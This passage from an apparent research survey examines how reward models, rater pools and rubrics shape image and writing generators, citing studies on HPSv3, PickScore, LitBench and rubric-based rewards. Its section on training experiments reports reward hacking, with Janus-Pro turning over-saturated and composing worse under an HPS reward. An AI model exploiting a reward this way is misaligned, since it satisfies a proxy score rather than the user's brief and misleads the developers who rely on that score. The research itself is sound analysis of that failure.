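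DanceFlux had similar trouble with negative emotions. The researchers asked for faces with a particular expression and used BLIP to score how well each picture showed it. Happy faces scored 0.50 with Flux Dev and 0.61 with DanceFlux, but the score fell from 0.51 to 0.27 for angry faces, from 0.50 to 0.33 for fearful ones and from 0.48 to 0.36 for sad ones.

To check whether DanceFlux simply can't infer what an intentionally bad picture should look like, the researchers gave it a finished one by Nano Banana, along with the anti-aesthetic prompt, and had it make a new version. DanceFlux raised the picture's HPSv3 score by 3.1 points, while Flux Krea, a related model tuned to one team's own taste, raised it by 2.2. So DanceFlux cleaned up the picture even when given an example of the requested result, although some of the increase seems to come from redrawing itself.

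Prompts for political art are closer to real commissions. On 20 pairs of pictures made for prompts about subjects such as war, pollution and inequality, HPSv3 scored DanceFlux's version higher than Flux Krea's every time. Guo and colleagues find DanceFlux's versions sanitised, and say its anti-war picture feels inappropriately warm. They decline to measure how critical a picture is and instead publish the pictures for readers to judge, so their claim of sanitising is untested. A panel of people who commission protest posters could test it by judging the pictures without knowing which model made each one.

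### Other experiments on training

In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in Flux with more ordinary requests. They trained the model on HPSv2.1 alone, using two methods, and then gave it 3,200 prompts that named particular kinds of face, artistic styles, layouts or photographic tones. In their examples, both trained versions produced one uniform look when the prompt asked for a "low key" (mostly dark) or black-and-white picture. Their measure of tonal range fell from 0.41 to 0.26 with one method and 0.17 with the other. Both versions also dropped from 0.66 to 0.52 on GenEval, a standard test of whether a picture contains the right objects in the right number and arrangement. The researchers were promoting their own remedy, so they had a reason to choose unflattering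 examples, but the GenEval scores don't depend on that choice.

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, found that images from a different generator, Janus-Pro, became vivid and over-saturated when it was trained on an HPS reward. Its aesthetic scores rose while measures of correct composition fell. The reward was also poor at detecting obvious defects. In 202 pairs where one picture had a fault such as a duplicated limb or a bent racket, HPS gave the other picture the higher score 108 times, about what chance would produce.

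The generator's tendencies before training also affect whether such a bias spoils pictures. *Follow-Your-Preference* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) studied inpainting, in which a model fills in a missing part of a picture. For each task, a generator made 16 candidates, a reward model scored them, and the researchers used direct preference optimisation to train the generator to favour the highest-scoring candidate over the lowest-scoring one. They repeated this with nine reward models and two generators.

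HPSv2 favoured bright light, crowded detail and vivid colour, while PickScore favoured dim light, simple composition and muted colour. One of the generators, BrushNet, already made vibrant pictures, and training on HPSv2 made them harshly bright, too detailed and unnatural in colour. The other, FLUX.1 Fill, made rather plain pictures, and training on HPSv2 made them more pleasant. Scores from GPT-4, used as an outside judge, fit this pattern. On the larger of two benchmarks, BrushNet scored 79.4 before training, 79.9 after training on HPSv2 and 82.7 after training on PickScore. FLUX.1 Fill scored 84.7 with HPSv2 and 84.2 with PickScore. When the researchers increased the HPSv2 training data, other reward models' scores kept rising but GPT-4's eventually fell. Several reward models seem to share HPSv2's biases, so a developer who checks one against another may miss the problem.

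A reward model with a fixed taste, one that doesn't depend on the brief, can therefore seem to improve a generator while it corrects an existing fault. For example, a generator that makes plain images will do better on holiday adverts and worse on memorial posters if it is pushed towards bright colour.

Optimising pictures with a reward model can also change things that the prompt leaves open. Abdel Magid and colleagues did this with individual pictures and found that using PickScore increased sexualised content much more for female subjects than for male ones. After optimisation with ImageReward or HPS, a classifier labelled more than 80% of pictures of Black subjects as White.

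### Objections to the test

The prompts in the main experiment are artificial. A model wrote them by combining faults from a rating guide, which produced requests people are unlikely to make, such as a picture of a pizza with random noise and flat light. A reward model might reasonably be worse at judging such requests, so the 38.1% figure is limited evidence about everyday use. This objection applies less to the photographs, whose blur was an artistic choice, and to requests for black-and-white pictures and frightened faces, which are common in commissioned work.

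The prompts are also unrealistic in stating the unattractive qualities outright, which made the task easier. The brief for a memorial poster, for example, may leave the designer to infer them. A reward model that favors bright images even when the prompt asks for dim light is unlikely to reliably favor dim ones when the brief only implies them.

A second objection is that Qwen, the model that wrote the prompts, also supplied the right answers. The researchers checked its answers against those of 18 people, who rated 40 cases between them. The weighted kappa was 0.80, and Qwen agreed with people 92.3% of the time, leaving out ties. The check was small and omitted pictures that might upset the raters, which probably removed some of the most relevant ones. A separate model, GPT-5 Chat, agreed with Qwen on 85.3% of pairs.

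Label errors can't explain why HPSv3 scored below 50%, however. Random errors move every scorer's measured accuracy towards 50%, so HPSv3's true accuracy would be slightly lower than the measured 38.1%. Even if the judge made errors at the rate found in the human check and all of them counted against HPSv3, correcting them would raise its accuracy only to about 46%. Small differences near the top of the ranking are less certain, because BLIP and CLIP agreed with Qwen about as often as people did.

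Favouring attractive pictures is a reasonable default when a prompt doesn't say how the picture should look, since most people who ask for a picture of a dog want a nice one. That default shouldn't apply to prompts that ask for unattractive results. Guo and colleagues accept that an average taste exists, but object to imposing it on users who have asked for something else.

Failing on unusual requests might be acceptable to a developer if they are rare and training improves pictures everywhere else, but the evidence for that improvement is mixed. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, training on HPS raised Janus-Pro's consistency with its prompts from 0.24 to 0.30 on one benchmark, and also increased its realism. Weak generators may have so much to gain that even a biased reward helps them follow instructions. Flux was a stronger generator to begin with, and training on HPSv2.1 made it worse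 even at including the right objects, so ordinary users were affected too.

Some developers are trying to get the benefits of preference training without its bias toward attractive images. Xu and colleagues use a separate reward for matching the prompt, which doesn't measure how attractive the image is. But they also reward portraits for facial attractiveness, which could work against a brief for, say, an exhausted miner.

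Nano Banana followed 99% of the anti-aesthetic prompts, and its ordinary pictures scored about as well as Flux Dev's, so a generator that makes attractive pictures by default can evidently still make ugly ones on request. Google hasn't disclosed enough about Nano Banana's training for outsiders to know whether it involved preference data or, if it did, how Google kept that data from overriding prompts. Nano Banana's success also doesn't show that reward models score such pictures correctly. Nano Banana generated the faces in the emotion test, and when the prompt called for anger, HPSv3 still preferred the happy face 81% of the time.

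## What changes when different people do the rating

HPSv3's bias toward happy faces may come partly from the people who labelled its training data, and a developer who suspects this can hire different raters. Ratings of creative work come mainly from three groups: users who vote on work they came to read or view, trained annotators who are paid to compare outputs under written instructions, and professionals who judge work in their own field. Developers have built reward models from each group's ratings, but the models usually differ in which texts or pictures were rated as well as in who rated them.

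### Reddit voters and expert editors

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post prompts, others answer with stories, and readers upvote the ones they like. Older stories have had longer to gather votes, so the researchers kept a pair of stories only if the more popular one was also newer and its lead was at least a quarter of its own votes. The more popular story was longer in 65% of the resulting pairs, so they dropped more pairs until length gave no advantage. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 more recent pairs for testing.

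A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to the training pairs agreed with the votes on 78% of the test pairs. It was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with an added layer that outputs a score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the general models prompted as judges, agreed on 73%. Larger but less carefully selected sets of votes gave worse results. A smaller Llama model levelled off at 65% when trained on 395,000 pairs selected without regard to posting dates. With 1.03 million pairs selected without regard to length, it reached 70% and strongly preferred longer stories.

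The reward model did less well on new stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and 46 crowd workers compared the reward model's highest-scoring story with its lowest-scoring one, with 10 to 13 people judging each pair. They chose the higher-scoring story 56.4% of the time, a small lead for the top of 64 stories over the bottom. The 2025 preprint of *LitBench* also reports that Claude's rankings did no better than chance in this test.

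Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained a model on experts' edits instead of votes. Their data consist of 1,282 machine-written paragraphs, each paired with a version that an expert had edited to improve it. The paper also describes these editors as students on master's programmes in creative writing. The edited version counts as the better one, and both versions have a quality score from 1 to 10. The researchers used 1,000 of these pairs to train ModernBERT-Large, a small model that processes text but doesn't generate it, both to pick the better of two paragraphs and to predict a single paragraph's score.

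The Writing Quality Reward Model agreed with the labels 74.3% of the time in a test on 4,729 comparisons from five datasets, while GPT-4o agreed 40.9% of the time. The 74.3% is a plain average over the datasets, and weighting them by size would give about 70%. The average is raised a good deal by Synthetic Mirror, a dataset that pairs human with machine writing and on which the Pangram detector also scores 100%.

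Nine professional writers then judged the model's choices. The researchers generated 100 first drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy, made 20 edited versions of each, and had the reward model pick the best. The writers ranked the model's pick against the first draft and a random edit. Its average rank was 1.58, ahead of 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the first draft. When the model scored one version higher than another, the writers agreed 66% of the time. Agreement was 55% when the scores differed by half a point or less, and 80% when they differed by more than three points. The writers agreed with this reward model more often than the crowd workers did with the Reddit one, but the two studies compared different kinds of text.

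For a later analysis, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors to the training data, each with a score of 10, and 80 by writing students published in literary magazines, each with a score of 7.5. They assigned these scores based on the writers' standing, without having anyone rate the paragraphs. The retrained model gave writing by award-winning authors a median score of 8.9, partly because it had been trained to score such authors highly, although most of the authors in the test were not in its training data.

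### Whether either model tests fitness

Neither model was built to test whether a text fits its prompt, and the Writing Quality Reward Model can't, because its input is only the paragraph or pair of paragraphs, without the writing instruction. In Mao and colleagues' terms, its whole reward depends on the response alone. It would give a funeral address the same score even if the brief had asked for a wedding toast. The nine professionals ranked texts by overall quality, so their agreement with the model doesn't tell us whether the winning versions suited their instructions better.

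The Reddit votes are harder to classify because readers on the forum can see the prompt and may reward a story for answering it well. One prompt asks for two sentences that will make the reader cry. The more popular answer is about a bereaved man who wishes he could wake up and find the death was a dream, and the less popular one is about a first love who comes back. The more popular answer seems closer to what the prompt asked for, but the votes don't show why readers preferred it. Fein and colleagues also don't state whether their reward model reads the prompt.

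Part of what the voters liked had little to do with the prompt. Fein and colleagues fitted a much simpler model to 32 features of the stories, and it predicted 61.2% of the votes. Stories did better with a protagonist's inner reflections and witty dialogue, and worse with long passages of world-building. Each feature's weight is the same for every prompt, so the model measures general appeal on this forum. The forum's taste doesn't represent everyone's, and the preprint cites reports that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged.

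### Both models on the same texts

Fein and colleagues also ran their reward model on the five datasets from the other benchmark, which allows a comparison between a model trained on lay votes and one trained on expert edits.

| Test set | Source of labels | Learned from Reddit votes | Learned from expert edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Experts | 50.2% | 99.8% |
| Art or Artifice | Experts | 47.2% | 80.6% |
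| LAMP, test part | Experts | 47.8% | 72.6% |
| Style Mimic | Experts | 66.8% | 67.3% |
| LM Arena | Public votes | 53.8% | 51.0% |

On the first three sets, the Reddit model agreed with experts about as often as chance would predict. Those sets all include machine-written text, and the Reddit model had learned only from stories by people, while the other model had learned from machine drafts and their corrections. The Reddit model may have failed because it had never learned what experts dislike about machine prose, rather than because Reddit votes teach a taste that experts don't share. Style Mimic suggests this explanation because its pairs contain only human writing, an excerpt by an award-winning author and an imitation by a writing student, and the two models did equally well on it.

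Style Mimic has only about 300 pairs, so a real difference of several points could have gone undetected. The two reward models also have different designs, and one is far larger. Still, if lay taste were the whole explanation, the Reddit model should have done badly on human writing too.

Different groups of lay voters also have different preferences. LM Arena's labels come from members of the public who compare chatbots' answers, and the model trained on Reddit votes predicted those labels only slightly better than chance.

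### Annotators who matched artists

Paying professionals for a million comparisons would be expensive, so Ma and colleagues used artists to set an entrance test for HPSv3's ordinary annotators. The annotators for the previous version had no special training in art, according to *Human Preference Score v2* (2023). For the new version, 20 professional artists labeled 600 pairs of pictures, and the artists reached 80% agreement. Each candidate then judged 20 of these pairs and had to match the artists on at least 16.

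Someone who guessed would pass this test less than 1% of the time, and someone who agreed with the artists on 80% of all pairs would still fail more than a third of the time. Between 9 and 19 of the successful candidates judged each pair in the main dataset. Average agreement was 76.5%, compared with 59.9% in the previous version's dataset. The developers also added about 332,000 pictures from Midjourney, using the users' own choices as labels, with no screening.

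The resulting reward model, HPSv3, predicts ordinary choices well. It predicted the choices of PickScore's users slightly better than PickScore did (72.8% against 70.5%), although PickScore had trained on such choices. But on Guo and colleagues' briefs for unattractive pictures, HPSv3 usually picked the wrong picture, while PickScore usually picked the right one. A model can therefore predict ordinary choices accurately and still misjudge which picture fits an unusual brief.

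The entrance test checked whether candidates liked the pictures that artists liked. Ma and colleagues mention no pairs in which the prompt called for something ugly, so an annotator could score 20 out of 20 without ever having to choose a blurred photograph because the client wanted blur. Artists might have chosen it, but the test would not have screened for annotators willing to do the same.

The filter for agreement above 95% may have made matters worse by discarding pairs in which looks and fitness conflict. Ma and colleagues also mention a 90% threshold, and they don't define agreement. If it is the share of annotators who chose the same picture, the 95% filter requires unanimity from a panel of 19 or fewer, because 18 out of 19 is 94.7%.

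In a hypothetical example, nine people rate two pictures, and the prettier one fits the brief less well. If each person has a 60% chance of choosing the prettier picture, all nine will agree about 1% of the time. If one picture is instead both prettier and fits the brief better, and each person has a 97% chance of choosing it, all nine will agree about 76% of the time. A rule that keeps only unanimous pairs would keep the second pair more than 70 times as often as the first.

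The filter would also exaggerate the raters' preference in the few conflicting pairs it kept. Raters split 60 to 40 on the first pair, but when all nine agree, they favour the prettier picture 38 times out of 39. The reward model would therefore learn from a near-certain preference. This is an inference from the procedure, since Ma and colleagues don't compare HPSv3 with a version that also learned from the discarded pairs. That comparison, run on briefs that call for unattractive pictures, would show how much harm the filter does.

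### One team's taste

The company Krea, which released the image model Flux Krea with Black Forest Labs in 2025, objected to pooling different people's tastes, and *the rise of opinionated models* (2025) quotes its team's explanation. The team thinks that large and varied data help with goals that have a right answer, such as legible text, correct anatomy and following the prompt. For taste, it calls mixing different people's preferences "almost adversarial". In its example, one user loves high-fashion photography and another prefers minimalist drawings. The team argues that a model could learn to please either of them, but one that learned from both would lean too weakly toward either style to satisfy anyone.

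Krea's team therefore trained the model towards its own artistic direction. It found that fewer than a million top-quality examples were enough for this last phase of training, according to *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), a set of notes on Krea's account. The team hand-picked pictures that met its standards, then ran a round of preference training, according to LoraAI's retelling, *BFL & Krea Release Major Open-Source Image Model Focused on Ultra-Realistic Details*. It was wary of automatic filters because it had found that a popular aesthetic scorer was biased towards women, blurred backgrounds, soft textures and bright images.

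Flux Krea, which was trained on one team's taste, beat earlier open models in people's comparisons, according to Black Forest Labs' announcement. A developer can evidently win votes without training on the average voter's taste, but this doesn't make the model better at following briefs. When *the rise of opinionated models* compares Flux Krea with an OpenAI model on a detailed description of a cat on a cabinet, it much prefers Flux Krea's picture but judges OpenAI's "unquestionably more correct". A house style is also fixed, so it will suit some briefs and not others.

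Krea has since moved away from offering one polished default. *Krea 2 Technical Report*, by Lee, Millon and colleagues, describes a successor meant to cover many styles. All of its human preference labels come from in-house staff who know the model's faults. The team used the preference data to train a reward for general aesthetics and built a separate reward for following the prompt. So Krea did not rely on its raters' taste alone to make the model follow the brief, even though it chose them with unusual care.

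### The question that raters answer

Changing the instructions given to raters may have some of the same effect as changing the raters. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, studied how far a face's attractiveness sways judgements of image quality. Their 47 participants ranked sets of four faces, all presented as AI-generated, and rated each face's attractiveness. Two faces in every set were real photographs. The researchers compared only those two, so a generator's mistakes could not explain the result.

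Participants tended to give the higher rank to the photograph whose subject they found more attractive, even when told to rank by "image fidelity/quality". The effect was stronger when they were told to rank by aesthetic preference, though the evidence for that difference is modest (p = 0.028 in a one-sided test). Some of the preference may have been a fair response to the picture, since a well-lit photograph can look sharper and more flattering.

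Mannering and colleagues then edited 100 faces to vary 40 features, such as hair colour and apparent age, one at a time, and scored the results with five reward models. Of the 40 features, attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the scores of HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64), HPSv3 (0.52) and MPS (0.49). For ImageReward it came fourth, at 0.30, and the correlation disappeared when each picture had its own detailed caption.

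The researchers suggest that ImageReward's annotators had better instructions, which stressed the match with the text, fidelity and harmlessness. HPS annotators had to consider "personal aesthetic appeal" among other things, and PickScore's users clicked the picture they personally preferred. ImageReward's annotators also described each picture and gave it numerical ratings before ranking, which may have made them look more carefully. In the new study, participants who took longer showed somewhat less bias, but the difference was not significant.

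This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one reward model. ImageReward also had its own quirks, and its strongest correlation was between narrow eyes and lower scores. It did worse than PickScore on Guo and colleagues' unattractive briefs, even though PickScore's instructions were the most personal. PickScore's users judged pictures made from their own prompts, which may have mattered more than the wording of the instructions.

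The two tests also measure different things. Mannering and colleagues scored the edited faces mainly with the caption "a photo of a face", so a reward model could favour a prettier face without contradicting the prompt. To test a direct conflict between prompt and reward, they asked three generators for "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted each generator's random starting point to raise the HPSv2.1 score. With the generator PixArt-α, attractiveness as estimated by another model rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, so raising the score moved the picture away from the prompt. Because this experiment used HPSv2.1, it leaves open whether a reward model with ImageReward's instructions would have favoured faces that matched the prompt.

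### Experts who differ and change their minds

A developer who hires experts must still decide which experts' ratings the model should match. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to get one language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to reproduce the individual scores of nine experts, three of them language-technology researchers and six of them IT industry workers. The experts had rated business proposals that AI systems wrote from patents, using six criteria such as innovativeness and technical validity. The team counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the expert's score exactly.

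Without any information about the experts, the model matched one expert's scores 34% of the time and another's 2%. Training a separate copy on a few of each expert's scores generally helped, but the highest match rate was only 46%. The experts evidently had very different standards, or at least used the scale very differently. An exact-match test can't distinguish between these, because an expert who always scored one point lower than the model would rank the proposals in the same order but never match its scores.

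Telling the model what the experts said they valued did not reliably help. Lin and colleagues made small targeted changes to the model's weights, first using only an expert's professional background and then adding the criteria the expert had written down. Adding the criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, by up to 13 percentage points, and raised it for one. Perhaps much of an expert's judgement is hard to put into words, or perhaps the experts, who wrote their criteria after the original scoring, described standards they had not used. Another method might also have made better use of the same descriptions.

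The experts' own scores also changed over time. When they rated some proposals again about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one point. Lin and colleagues don't state how many scores this covers, but the percentages are all multiples of one eighth, so there may have been as few as eight. A one-point change also doesn't necessarily change which of two proposals someone prefers, and preference training mostly uses that choice.

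The results for single qualities are more relevant to briefs. The model's average accuracy was 33% to 36% on technical validity, market size and specificity, which Lin and colleagues describe as easier to judge from the proposal itself. It was 6% on whether anyone needed the product and 4% on innovativeness. Meeting a real need is much closer to fitness than being specific is. If creative work is similar, expert labels may be hardest to learn from on the question a client cares about. But 4% is lower than guessing would achieve even on a ten-point scale, so the model probably scored these qualities consistently too high or too low, and may have ranked the proposals better than its accuracy suggests.

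### The missing experiment

None of the works cited here trains one version of a model on lay labels and another on expert labels of the same outputs, then measures how well each version's work fits new briefs. So the case for hiring experts depends on comparisons in which the texts, model designs and instructions changed along with the raters.

Some of the necessary labels already exist. In the experiment on imitating named authors, experts and general readers judged the same 240 pairs of excerpts, and some of them judged fidelity to the author as well as quality. That is probably too few to train a good reward model, since the Writing Quality Reward Model needed 1,000 pairs, but it would be enough for a pilot.

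A full experiment would also have to vary what raters are asked to do. Lay and expert raters could each judge one set of pairs without seeing the brief and another with instructions to prioritize it. Researchers would then train a copy of the same generator on each of the four sets of labels. People who know each brief's purpose and audience would judge the results without knowing which copy made them. If both copies trained on ratings made with the brief beat the other two, developers could make outputs fit the brief better by rewriting the rating instructions, which costs much less than hiring professionals.

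## What changes when the criteria are written down

Rating instructions can include a rubric, which lists every quality that counts and its weight. Some developers now train models directly on rubrics. A person or a model writes criteria for a task, an LLM judge scores each output on every criterion, and the weighted total becomes the reward. Nobody has to choose between two outputs, so general appeal can raise the reward only if the criteria mention it or it sways the judge.

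### From criteria to a reward

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, describe open-source software that works in this way. If criterion k has a weight wₖ, and the judge gives an output a score sₖ between 0 and 1 on it, then

reward = Σ wₖ · sₖ / Σ wₖ

The software asks the judge about each criterion separately, because a judge that considers them all at once may let a strong impression on one affect the others. A rubric can also subtract points for a fault by giving it a negative weight. The software divides the total points by the sum of the positive weights only, and keeps the final reward between 0 and 1.

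The numbers in this example are invented. A woman wants a two-minute eulogy for her father, who drove a bus for 31 years, and she supplies four stories about him. Eulogy A has graceful sentences about rivers and evening light but none of the stories. Eulogy B tells the stories in plain, sometimes clumsy prose.

| Criterion | First weights | Second weights | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
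| Fluent, varied sentences | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Vivid imagery | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shows who the man was | 2 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Lasts about two minutes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward with first weights | | | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Reward with second weights | | | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The judge scores every criterion correctly, including giving A nothing for showing who the man was. A still wins under the first weights because the two style criteria make up 70% of the total. If the other criteria stay in the same proportion to one another, B overtakes A once the criterion about the man has more than about 38% of the weight. Taking off 4 points for stock phrases could also reverse the result, since it would cut A's reward under the first weights to 0.4.

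Training would widen these gaps. Suppose the starting model writes both kinds of address equally often and the penalty setting β is 0.2, as in the poster example. Training with the first weights would make addresses like A about 4.5 times as common as addresses like B, while training with the second would make addresses like B about 7 times as common as those like A.

People can also set weights without meaning to. Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026), in *Writer-R1*, point out that a requirement missing from the rubric earns no direct reward, and that a duplicated one counts for too much. A list with separate entries for fluency, elegance and rhythm rewards much the same quality three times. Their own system also gives more weight to criteria with longer scales, because it adds up raw scores and divides by the highest possible total. The scales have five to eight levels of two points each, so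 a criterion with eight levels counts for roughly 60% more than one with five, whether or not it matters more to the reader.

### How one essay rubric produced its total

In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) broke down the total scores from a real rubric by criterion. Three undergraduates studying Korean language and literature scored 30 argumentative essays in Korean on 16 criteria worth 100 points in total. School students wrote six of the essays, and GPT-4o, Solar, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1 wrote six each. Every model's average was higher than the students'. The table shows the criteria that most widened or narrowed the gap.

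| Criterion (maximum) | Students | LLMs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and standard usage (10) | 5.28 | 10.00 | +4.72 |
| Register suited to the genre (5) | 1.39 | 4.86 | +3.47 |
| Complete paragraphs (5) | 2.11 | 4.58 | +2.47 |
| Sentence construction (10) | 7.00 | 9.15 | +2.15 |
| Natural Korean phrasing (5) | 3.89 | 2.71 | −1.18 |
| Creative content (10) | 4.44 | 1.39 | −3.06 |
| All 16 criteria (100) | 53.44 | 71.79 | +18.35 |

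Spelling and register account for 45% of the gap. The rubric gives full marks for spelling to any essay with errors in fewer than 1% of its words, and every LLM essay received them. The students did better on creative content and natural phrasing, and tied with the best model on creative expression.

However, the weights alone did not put the models ahead. The students still came last when Park and Han weighted all 16 criteria equally, or weighted content, organisation and expression equally. By their published averages, creative content would need about seven times its current weight for the students to draw level with the models overall. The LLM essays also had more evidence and kept closer to the set topic. For keeping to the topic, the models averaged 4.97 out of 5 and the students averaged 3.67.

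A developer who gave creativity that much weight would run into another problem, because the readers disagreed about it, and writing the criteria down had not given them a shared idea of what each one meant. Park and Han measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement. For the average of the three readers, it was 0.82 on the total, 0.41 on creative content, 0.36 on creative expression and 0.23 on natural phrasing. One reader rated every model's phrasing as more natural than the students', while another gave the students 4.17 out of 5 and no model more than 0.83.

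The rubric also did not assess part of the models' brief, which was to write as an elementary, middle or high school student. Readers applied the same rubric at every level, so a model that wrote convincingly like a ten-year-old would have lost marks for spelling, register and paragraphing. The elementary pupils' essays averaged 42.5 points, and the models' imitations of elementary pupils averaged 67.3.

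These results come from a very small study, with only two student essays at each school level and models that are now outdated. Schools don't use the study's rubric, which the readers had adapted from a national framework, raising expression from 10 of 45 points to 50 of 100. Before they helped write the rubric, the readers had seen which essays in an earlier batch came from LLMs. They also guessed each essay's source while scoring, which may have affected the marks.

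### Preferences that the criteria don't capture

A rubric can include only the qualities that its writers can put into words. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much this leaves out. They built their dataset, CreativePreferences, from 317 million existing judgements rather than hiring raters. The judgements cover 2.8 million texts in mathematics, software, law, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. The researchers turned them into 42 prediction tasks. Some involve predicting whether a gatekeeper, such as a publisher, accepted a text. Others involve predicting which texts experts picked from a larger pool, or which ones attracted the most votes, followers or readers.

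Spangher and colleagues compared three kinds of model. A program model uses only features that a program can compute, such as how a story divides into paragraphs. A criteria model adds criteria written in ordinary language, which an LLM judge scores. For stories, the strongest criteria included deliberate contrasts of image and tone, and prose that reads smoothly aloud. The third, which they call the full model, is Llama 3.1 8B trained directly on the texts and people's choices. They trained it with and without the criteria scores and used whichever version did better.

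They measured each model's accuracy by its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen text that people did not prefer. Guessing gives 0.5. The share of the recoverable preference that written criteria capture is therefore

share = (AUC of the criteria model − 0.5) / (AUC of the full model − 0.5)

"Recoverable" here means only what the full model learned, so the share doesn't measure preferences that no model could predict. The table applies the formula to the published AUCs for some of the fiction and humour tasks.

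| What the models predicted | Programs | With written criteria | Full model | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upvotes for stories on r/WritingPrompts | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| Followers of serials on RoyalRoad | 0.610 | 0.632 | 0.699 | 66% |
| Upvotes for jokes on r/Jokes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Stories in the Wigleaf Top 50 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.593 | No gap |

Written criteria captured 57% of the recoverable preference in the crowd's votes on stories. They did much better on jokes, which Spangher and colleagues had expected to be among the hardest texts to explain in words.

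The paper reports no gap for experts' best-of lists in fiction, but this finding rests on one task, the Wigleaf Top 50. A guest editor chooses this list of very short stories from another editor's longlist. All the models performed close to chance on it. The full model may have done no better than the criteria because there was nothing more to find, or because it had too few examples. The Wigleaf set has 1,568 stories, compared with 96,080 for the Reddit votes. Adding written criteria to the programs didn't reliably improve the predictions either. The result therefore doesn't show that rubrics capture experts' taste in fiction.

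The wider pattern is better supported. Across the 28 tasks with a usable full model, written criteria captured the largest share of experts' selections and the smallest share of community votes. The gap tended to be larger when more people took part in each decision (correlation of 0.46). Spangher and colleagues suggest that large groups develop unstated shared norms. If so, a rubric can replace a jury's votes better than a crowd's.

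### Could better criteria close the gap?

The researchers may not have found the right criteria. They used four automatic methods to propose them, and increasing the number for the Reddit stories from 8 to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, with the gains levelling off by the end. They also adapted a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have yet to see, based on how often new searches find something new. The result suggested that further searching of the same kind would add little.

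Better wording and stronger judges did not close the gap either. Optimising the instructions for every criterion added at most 0.05 to the AUC across tasks, and the estimated benefit of an ideal judge was at most 0.031. Combining the scores in more complicated ways made no difference, and using separate sets of criteria for different kinds of story made almost none. The criteria left a large part of the full model's scores for the Reddit stories unexplained, and adding that part to the criteria model raised its AUC from 0.665 to 0.773.

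The full model might instead have had an unfair advantage from learning features that predict votes but are unrelated to quality, such as when a story was posted. Spangher and colleagues looked for such features and removed their influence. This control affects the 57% figure more than the others do. As they removed more of these features, the full model's AUC on Reddit stories fell from 0.79 towards 0.73. Using 0.73 and leaving the criteria model at 0.665 would raise the share captured to about 72%. That is likely too high, because the same correction would probably lower the criteria model's AUC as well. A substantial gap remains, but its size depends on which features one counts as irrelevant to quality.

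The researchers do not claim to have measured tacit knowledge, meaning what people know but can't put into words. They have ruled out several other explanations for the gap, which is weaker evidence than identifying its cause. They also can't separate a preference that readers share but don't state from differences between individual readers. All the criteria came from automatic searches or existing lists, and a rubric written for the study by a fiction editor might have captured more.

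### What choosing by criteria loses

A gap in AUC matters in practice only if it changes which text a model selects. Spangher and colleagues took groups of stories that people had written for the same prompt and had the criteria model and the full model each pick one. They define selection regret as

regret = share of groups where the full model picks a text people chose − the same share for the criteria model

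For stories, the regret was +0.061 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.107), so choosing by written criteria would miss the readers' choice about six more times in 100 groups than the full model would. When the models disagreed and one of them was right, the full model was right about 60% of the time. Regret was positive in 13 of the 16 tasks where the researchers could measure it. The loss is modest, but a training run makes many thousands of such comparisons.

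The researchers then turned to generated text, collecting 18 outputs per prompt from three language models under six different instructions and adding human-written ones. On average, the full model's top-ranked output was at about the 70th percentile of the criteria model's ranking, while the criteria model's top-ranked output was only at about the 60th percentile of the full model's. A random pick would be near the 50th. Selecting by the written criteria therefore kept little of what the full model had learned from people's choices, while selecting with the full model kept more of the written criteria.

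Across 7,236 generated stories, the criteria model gave more weight to escalation, payoff and dialogue, and the full model gave more to rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. For a prompt about a necromancer, for example, the criteria model preferred a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue and had top scores for escalation and payoff but zero for voice. The full model preferred a first-person account without dialogue, which had zero for escalation and payoff and a top score for voice. People can evidently name the qualities that the criteria model gave less weight to, but it is harder to describe them precisely enough for a judge to recognise them.

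Spangher and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. The experiment is only suggestive, because nobody read the generated stories to judge which were better, and the researchers did not train a generator on either model. Part of the difference is also built in, because the criteria model can't learn from anything the criteria omit, whereas the full model can still learn from the criteria.

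Votes on a story forum largely measure general appeal, so a rubric that predicted them perfectly could still reward a funeral address that doesn't meet the client's brief. A brief also includes some requirements that votes don't reveal. The study gives a reason to doubt that a rubric can replace readers' taste, but it doesn't measure how well a rubric can represent a brief.

### Training on rubrics

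Rao and Callison-Burch trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with rubric rewards on 402 prompts with complicated instructions. Each prompt had about seven yes-or-no criteria that experts had curated, and Gemini 3 Flash judged the responses. On 81 prompts kept out of training, the average reward rose from 0.756 to 0.795 halfway through the run, and the number of responses that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30. Near the end of training, the average had fallen to 0.629.

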